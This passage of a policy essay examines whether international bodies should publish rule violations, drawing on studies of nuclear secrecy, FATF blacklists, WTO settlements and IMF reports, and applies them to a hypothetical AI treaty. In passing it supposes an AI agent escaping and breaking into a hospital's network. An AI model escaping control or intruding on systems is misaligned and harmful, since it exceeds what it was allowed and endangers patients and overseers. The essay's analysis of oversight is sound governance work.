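International bodies handle violations more publicly when they need others to act. Exporters can't stop selling a chemical to North Korea unless they know about the suspension, and banks can't apply extra checks to a listed country if the list is secret. Publication also lets other members see that the body has treated countries alike.

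The Aarhus committee can be unusually open because it depends less on the accused government. The complainant provides the evidence, which often concerns a public decision, and the committee's members answer to no government. Evidence about an AI failure may include unpublished security flaws or a developer's training methods, so an AI body could more safely copy the committee's practice of accepting complaints from the public than its practice of publishing case files.

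Some of the secrecy has a less respectable purpose, which is to protect the governments that write the rules, since they may one day be accused themselves. Governments also often need each other's agreement to publish anything critical, as in the dispute over eastern China. Even committee membership can become contentious. In 2026 the ozone treaty's members had to hold an extraordinary meeting to fill five of the Implementation Committee's ten seats.

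Such problems would be worse for an AI committee, because few countries have companies that build the most advanced models. When Azerbaijan and Saudi Arabia left the room in Bangkok, eight members remained to consider their cases. If the United States and China had to leave an AI committee whenever it discussed their developers, the committee would lose much of its expertise and most of its political influence. If they stayed, either might block a finding against itself.

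### What exists for AI

No international body yet has comparable powers over advanced AI. The Hiroshima Process of the G7, a group of seven large economies, comes closest to regular public reporting. Under it, the G7 published a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in 2023. Developers can answer a questionnaire about how they follow the code, including how they assess risks and manage incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has published the answers since 2025.

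The reports are public, but developers write them and decide what to leave out, so they never have to disclose trade secrets. The reporting process is not an enforcement procedure, because no panel hears complaints or decides whether a developer has broken the code, and a developer that stops reporting faces no penalty. The developer in the opening example could truthfully describe its policy of waiting for an outside laboratory without mentioning the release that violated it.

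After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the US government announced a channel for communicating with China about AI incidents, along with a regular dialogue, Axios reported. If an American developer's agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network, the US government could use the channel to explain that the breach was an accident and not an attack. That might prevent retaliation even if the public never heard of the explanation.

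Governments usually keep exchanges of this kind confidential, and nothing in the announcement suggested that this channel would be different. The channel gives neither government a way to find the other in breach or impose a penalty. It is also unclear whether the hospital would be told anything. In the Medicare case, the Australian public learned of the breach because the prime minister chose to reveal it.

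The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, looks more like the treaties above. Governments that join must report periodically to a conference of the parties on how they are carrying it out. The conference decides the format and process of these reports. The convention doesn't set up a committee to hear complaints about violations.

### How an AI agreement could disclose violations

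*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to specifying public outcomes. It proposes an international organisation, modelled on arrangements in aviation, shipping and the Financial Action Task Force, that would certify countries whose AI rules meet a common standard. Other countries could then ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries.

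Customs officers would have to know which countries had lost their certificates, so those losses would need to be public, but the inspection reports behind them could stay confidential. A certificate covers a whole country, so if one were lost because the government had ignored one developer's late test, careful developers in that country would lose export sales too. They would then have a reason to press their government to act against the careless developer, but also a reason to help hide the failure.

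An agreement would need to settle in advance who could stop publication. If every member had to consent, the accused government could veto a finding against itself. The WTO avoids this by having members adopt a panel's ruling unless all of them agree to reject it, which the winner is unlikely to do. An AI agreement could similarly have an independent panel publish its finding after a fixed period unless every member objected, while letting the panel withhold technical details that attackers could use.

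A government could also get around such a rule by appealing, as at the WTO, where the losing side can block a ruling by taking it to an appeals body that can't hear cases. An AI agreement would therefore have to allow publication during an appeal. Some governments would then face published findings that a later panel overturns, so the agreement should also require that panel to publish the reversal just as prominently.

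## Whether exposing violations strengthens international rules

An agreement that requires a panel to publish its findings rests on the assumption that publicity makes governments keep their promises. The usual argument is that a government caught breaking a rule may stop because it faces criticism at home, pressure from abroad and perhaps sanctions. Publicity should also reassure governments that obey, since a country that gives up an advantage under a treaty fears being the only one to do so. It can keep its promise more comfortably if it trusts a monitor to expose cheats.

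Studies of human rights typically find that public condemnation pushes governments towards compliance. But unlike a government that secretly builds a weapon, one that mistreats its own citizens rarely makes other countries less safe.

### How publicity can weaken a rule

In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), Carnegie and Carson accept that exposure often helps but describe two ways it can lead more countries to break a rule.

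Exposing violations may weaken international rules through what has been called the pessimism mechanism. People often obey a rule because they think that nearly everyone else does and that they would stand out by breaking it. Research on tax compliance and juvenile gangs suggests that people keep believing this when violations stay hidden. A government that learns how many others have cheated may conclude that cheating would hurt its reputation less than it had thought.

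One violation is enough to trigger the threat mechanism. If a country learns that a rival has gained a dangerous advantage by breaking the rule, it may break the rule too in self-defence, even if every other country still obeys it.

Suppose ten countries promise not to train AI models above a certain size. News that four have broken the promise could make the other six pessimistic and less willing to keep it. A single country's reported violation could be enough to discourage its main military rival from complying.

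Carnegie and Carson modeled an enforcer, a government that discovers one country breaking a rule and decides whether to tell a third country. The enforcer wants both countries to obey, but hiding a violation has a small downside, for instance because someone may later expose the cover-up. In the table, each obedient country is worth 10 to the enforcer and hiding the violation subtracts 1. The third country obeys as long as it doesn't know about the violation.

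| Situation | Enforcer's result if it publicises | Enforcer's result if it hides the violation |
|---|---|---|
| The violator would give way under pressure | 20 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| The violator would persist, but the third country would still obey | 10 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| The violator would persist, and the third country would follow it | 0 | 10 − 1 = 9 |

The enforcer gains by hiding a violation only in the last row, where it can't stop the violator and expects the news to lead someone else to break the rules. In the other rows, it does better by following the conventional advice and exposing the violation.

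### What the US did with nuclear intelligence

Carnegie and Carson tested this prediction on 13 secret nuclear weapons programmes from after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took shape in the late 1960s. They relied heavily on declassified American intelligence reports and policy memos to judge whether US officials expected each country to give way, and whether they expected other countries to respond by seeking nuclear weapons. They then recorded whether the US had shared or hidden what it knew.

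| Risk that other countries would follow | Violator likely to give way | Violator unlikely to give way |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Algeria, Libya: publicised | Brazil, Argentina: publicised |
| High | North Korea, Iraq after 1990, Taiwan, South Korea: publicised | Israel, India, Pakistan, Iraq before 1990, South Africa: hidden |

By 1969 the US had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon and that no American pressure would make it disarm. Officials feared that if the weapon became known, Egypt and Syria would ask for Soviet nuclear protection and countries outside the region would be less likely to sign the new Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Henry Kissinger, then President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". That September, Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, agreed to keep the arsenal secret. *The New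 York Times* reported on it the following year, but officials had expected leaks and hoped enough doubt would remain to restrain other countries.

Officials also thought that Brazil would resist pressure, but they still publicised its nuclear programme. They judged that Brazil and Argentina were rivals but not enemies, so neither was likely to build a bomb out of fear of the other.

The US expected pressure to work on South Korea. It warned potential nuclear suppliers, leaked information to the press and threatened to withhold loans and military aid. South Korea suspended its nuclear weapons programme in December 1976.

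Carnegie and Carson use "publicity" broadly, as the South Korean case shows. They count privately telling another government or authorising a leak, as well as making an official accusation, because any of these gives other countries information they lacked. The case therefore supports confidential warnings to the right governments about as much as it supports public naming.

A simpler explanation for the secrecy is that the US was protecting its allies from the sanctions that American law could require against a country caught developing nuclear weapons. Carnegie and Carson reply that the US also hid the nuclear programmes of India and Iraq, which were not its allies. They concede that Pakistan's case has more than one adequate explanation.

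The documents are good evidence of how officials reasoned, since nobody wrote them for the public. But they can't show that secrecy worked, because Egypt might never have acquired nuclear weapons even if the US had announced Israel's arsenal in 1969. The researchers also had to classify officials' opinions as "likely" or "unlikely", and someone else might judge a few of the 13 cases differently.

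### Why selective secrecy erodes trust

An enforcer's silence reassures governments less once they know that it hides some violations. Suppose a country thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is cheating. If the enforcer detects every violation and always announces it, silence means that the rival is obeying. If the enforcer hides half of the violations it detects, there is a 10% chance that the rival is cheating and the enforcer says nothing, and an 80% chance that the rival is obeying. A country that hears nothing should therefore put the risk of cheating at 10/90, or about 11%. That may be enough to make it start a programme of its own, even if its rival is obeying.

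The enforcer can't easily solve this by promising to reveal everything, because it will want to break the promise whenever it finds a violation it can't reverse and others would copy. Carnegie and Carson suggest that an international organisation may be more reliable, since many governments take part in its work and it has less freedom to hide a finding. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered how far Iraq had got with the programme the US had kept quiet about. The IAEA gained stronger powers in the following years, and Carnegie and Carson think mistrust of American secrecy may be part of the reason.

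### Secret evidence for public findings

An international organisation can make a violation public while keeping the evidence secret. In *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), Carnegie and Carson argue that governments and companies often know about violations but stay silent because of what their evidence would reveal. A satellite image shows how good the satellite is, and a caller who learns that a call was intercepted can change phones. In a trade dispute, a company may have to disclose its costs and prices to prove that a foreign subsidy has hurt it. If an organisation can examine such evidence without passing it on, its members have less reason to withhold it.

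*Sensitive Information in Global Governance*, a chapter of the book, surveys the confidentiality rules of 106 international organisations and finds them surprisingly common. Governments evidently think they need these rules, but having them on paper may do little to bring in evidence. Carnegie and Carson looked for a more direct effect in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), an article on intelligence that governments gave to the IAEA. They conclude that a properly equipped organisation can analyse and act on such material while protecting it from wide release.

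This argument for secrecy is easier to reconcile with publicity than the one about Israel. The organisation can announce that a country broke the rule without revealing how it found out. But outsiders must then take the finding partly on trust, and the accused government can call it a fabrication.

### Public lists and the behaviour of banks

Researchers disagree about whether banks act on the Financial Action Task Force's public lists. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that banks and investors do much of the enforcing. A listing signals that money in a country carries more risk, and they may respond by limiting the country's access to capital, which gives its government a financial reason to change its laws. This works only if markets trust the task force's judgement and the listed country is competing for capital.

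The strongest statistical support for the idea that markets give the FATF's lists their influence is that listed countries tended to have lower cross-border banking liabilities, roughly what their banks owe abroad. But Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, question this explanation. Later tests, which used a fuller record of the lists and methods better suited to countries being listed at different times, found no statistically significant link between listing and bank liabilities, portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid.

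Banks have good reasons to pay the lists little attention. They have to check clients against dozens or even hundreds of lists, some of which conflict. Many also buy up-to-date risk profiles of individual clients from specialist companies, and such a profile is more useful than a warning about a whole country.

Yet many governments commit to the task force's standards, apparently because they believe a listing would hurt them. A finance minister who expects investors to leave will press for a new law even if they would have stayed. Publicity can therefore work through fear of a penalty that rarely arrives, though the fear may fade if governments notice that listed countries do no worse. Publicity also seems better at producing laws than at changing conduct, since governments often adopt the standards without making sure their banks follow them.

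### What private settlements cost other countries

Governments settle many WTO disputes in private consultations, before a panel rules. This spares the accused government a public defeat, but the two sides can agree on terms that hurt other countries. WTO rules forbid such terms. If Japan lifts a barrier to American apples, for example, it must lift the same barrier for apples from New Zealand.

Kucik and Pelc (2015), in *Measuring the Cost of Privacy*, looked for the effects of such deals in 242 disputes that began between 1995 and 2011. They tracked the accused country's imports of the disputed product from the complaining country and from other members for five years after each dispute, accounting for earlier trade and the size of each economy.

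| How the dispute ended | Typical yearly imports from the complainant | Complainant's advantage over others |
|---|---|---|
| Early private settlement | $750,000, against $484,000 from others | About 55% |
| Public ruling | – | 4%, too small to distinguish from chance |

The article reports the advantage after private settlements as 68%, but its dollar figures imply 55%. Either way, the advantage almost disappeared when a public ruling had set out the facts.

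Kucik and Pelc considered whether complainants had more to gain in the disputes that settled early. They found that those disputes were not more often about measures aimed at one country, such as anti-dumping duties. According to FORRT's entry on *Measuring the Cost of Privacy*, other researchers used the original data and code to reproduce most of the seven results they tested, but one estimate fell slightly below the range they would accept. This supports the calculations but doesn't test the findings on new disputes.

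Secrecy makes trade settlements hard to challenge. When Hungary and Croatia settled a dispute in 2003, their notice to the WTO was a single sentence. But after a public ruling in a dispute over hormone-treated beef, Uruguay could see that the settlement favoured the type of beef the US exported, and it objected.

Letting other governments attend settlement talks seems to help countries outside the dispute. Kucik and Pelc estimate that one additional observer raised imports from uninvolved countries by nearly 80% after an early settlement. That is a surprisingly large effect for one observer, and disputes that attract observers may differ in ways the researchers couldn't measure, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Observers also made early settlement less likely. Kucik and Pelc blame the secrecy of the final terms more than the privacy of the talks, which suggests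 that governments could keep negotiating in private if someone reviewed the deal afterward.

### Whether publication made IMF reports less candid

Supporters of confidentiality would expect reports to become blander once they are published, and this can be checked against the experience of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Its staff regularly review each member's economy and report to the Fund's Executive Board. The Fund kept these reports secret for decades, tried publishing them in 1999 and moved to presumed publication in 2004, although a government can still object. According to *IMF Decides Against Mandatory Disclosure of Article IV Reports* (2003), most of the Board's directors wanted more openness, but many others feared that presumed publication would "undermine the candor of discussions".

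The 1999 trial gave them some reason to worry. *Transparency Policy*, Mannathoko's study for the Fund's own evaluation office, reports that governments asked for many corrections and deletions, and that rich countries asked for the most. The Board then limited deletions to information that could disturb markets, so a government could remove a forecast that might start a run on its currency but not a criticism that would embarrass its finance minister. Governments seeking loans could also put especially sensitive plans in confidential letters, but only 15 countries did so between 2002 and 2009.

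A decade after the trial, an internal IMF review found that a minority of the changes had still toned down a report's message. It also concluded that the rules had helped keep the original reports candid. By 2024 the IMF was publishing about 96% to 98% of Board documents, including policy papers.

The IMF surveyed national authorities, mainly finance ministries and central banks, for its *2024 Review of the Fund's Transparency Policy and Open Archives Policy*. Of the respondents, 99% said the rules adequately protected the staff's candour and independence, but 48% also thought that political sensitivity might have made reports less candid or weakened their messages. Both can be true if the rules stop governments from cutting criticism but can't stop economists from softening it in the first draft. Among IMF officials who lead country visits, 74% said that governments and their representatives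 at the Fund had not pressed them to tone down a report, but 47% said the need to stay on good terms could limit their candour.

Only 39% of the authorities replied, and the Fund was asking about its own policy. The surveys also can't separate the effect of publication from that of ordinary diplomacy, because an economist who has to return next year might soften even a secret report. A better test would compare confidential drafts from before 1999 with published reports on similar problems. On the present evidence, publication probably reduced the Fund's candour, but by much less than opponents of publication had feared.

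### When exposure helps and when it harms

Much of the disagreement comes from studying different kinds of rule. The task force lists countries for failures that others rarely need to copy. If one country lets criminals open bank accounts, its neighbour doesn't become safer by doing the same. The US hid what it knew about other countries' nuclear programmes, which could have led their neighbours to build bombs too. Exposure is therefore much riskier when a violation gives a country an advantage that its rivals can match only by breaking the rule too.

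Exposure also helps more when somebody can penalise the violator, or when the violator believes that somebody can. Small economies that need foreign capital have reason to fear being put on a public list of violators, while a very large economy can expect banks to keep dealing with it. If the penalty would reverse the violation, the enforcer should publicise it even when nervous rivals are watching, because they will also see the violator back down.

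The need to keep evidence from secret sources confidential seldom justifies shielding the violator from exposure. The trade disputes suggest that keeping outcomes secret is also risky, because governments that negotiate a private deal may leave the losses to those who took no part in the talks.

### An AI agreement among a few competitors

Nobody has tested these conditions on an AI agreement, so applying them to one requires inference. Suppose the United States, China and a few other countries agree to limit how their developers train the most advanced models.

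Exposing an accident would be fairly safe. If a Chinese developer's agent escaped and broke into a hospital's network, no American developer would gain by letting its own agents escape. Other countries could check their systems, and the news would give them no new reason to abandon the agreement. Exposing the late laboratory test is less clearly safe. A rival that learned of it might start skipping tests to win back the nine days, but nine days is a small advantage, and the developer that tested late could easily promise to wait next time.

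Secretly training a model far above the agreed limit would be much closer to the nuclear cases. The other side might fear falling behind permanently and start a larger training run of its own. Members would also lose confidence in the agreement quickly, because one cheat among five is a fifth of the membership. With the payoffs in the first table, the enforcer should publicise a violation only when the chance of making the violator give way is above 45% (20 × 0.45 = 9), assuming rivals would copy any violator that persisted.

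That calculation counts only how many countries obey and leaves out what a hidden violation might do to everyone else. A government that doesn't know about a dangerous model can't prepare for an attack that uses it, and Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that countries most concerned with defending themselves may want as much information as possible. The violation also might not stay secret, because researchers change jobs and large data centres are hard to conceal.

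The market reaction to a public finding of a violation would probably hurt some members much more than others. A small country that relied on imported chips or foreign cloud services would have reason to fear such a finding. The US and China have large home markets and their own leading developers, so either might decide it could tolerate the embarrassment. Customers abroad could still pressure individual companies, unless the forbidden model was too good to give up.

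Some evidence would come from spies, or from employees whose managers could identify them from a single detail, so an independent panel should receive it in confidence. In the nuclear cases, the best-informed government was the US, which was judging other countries' programmes, but in AI the best-informed governments would often be those whose own companies were under suspicion. Neither Washington nor Beijing should therefore decide alone what other governments learn.

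One workable rule would be a much shorter version of the private year that the Financial Action Task Force allows before listing a country. The panel would tell all member governments about a serious violation immediately, give the violator a few weeks to reverse it, and then publish the violation along with any correction. Rivals would know enough to protect themselves in the meantime. The rule would not remove the threat mechanism, because the rivals most likely to respond are among the governments told first, but it would give them a reason to wait a few weeks before responding.

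The members should also have to publish the terms of any settlement. Otherwise the US might overlook a Chinese violation in return for China's silence about an American one, and the remaining members would keep obeying limits that the two largest had privately abandoned.
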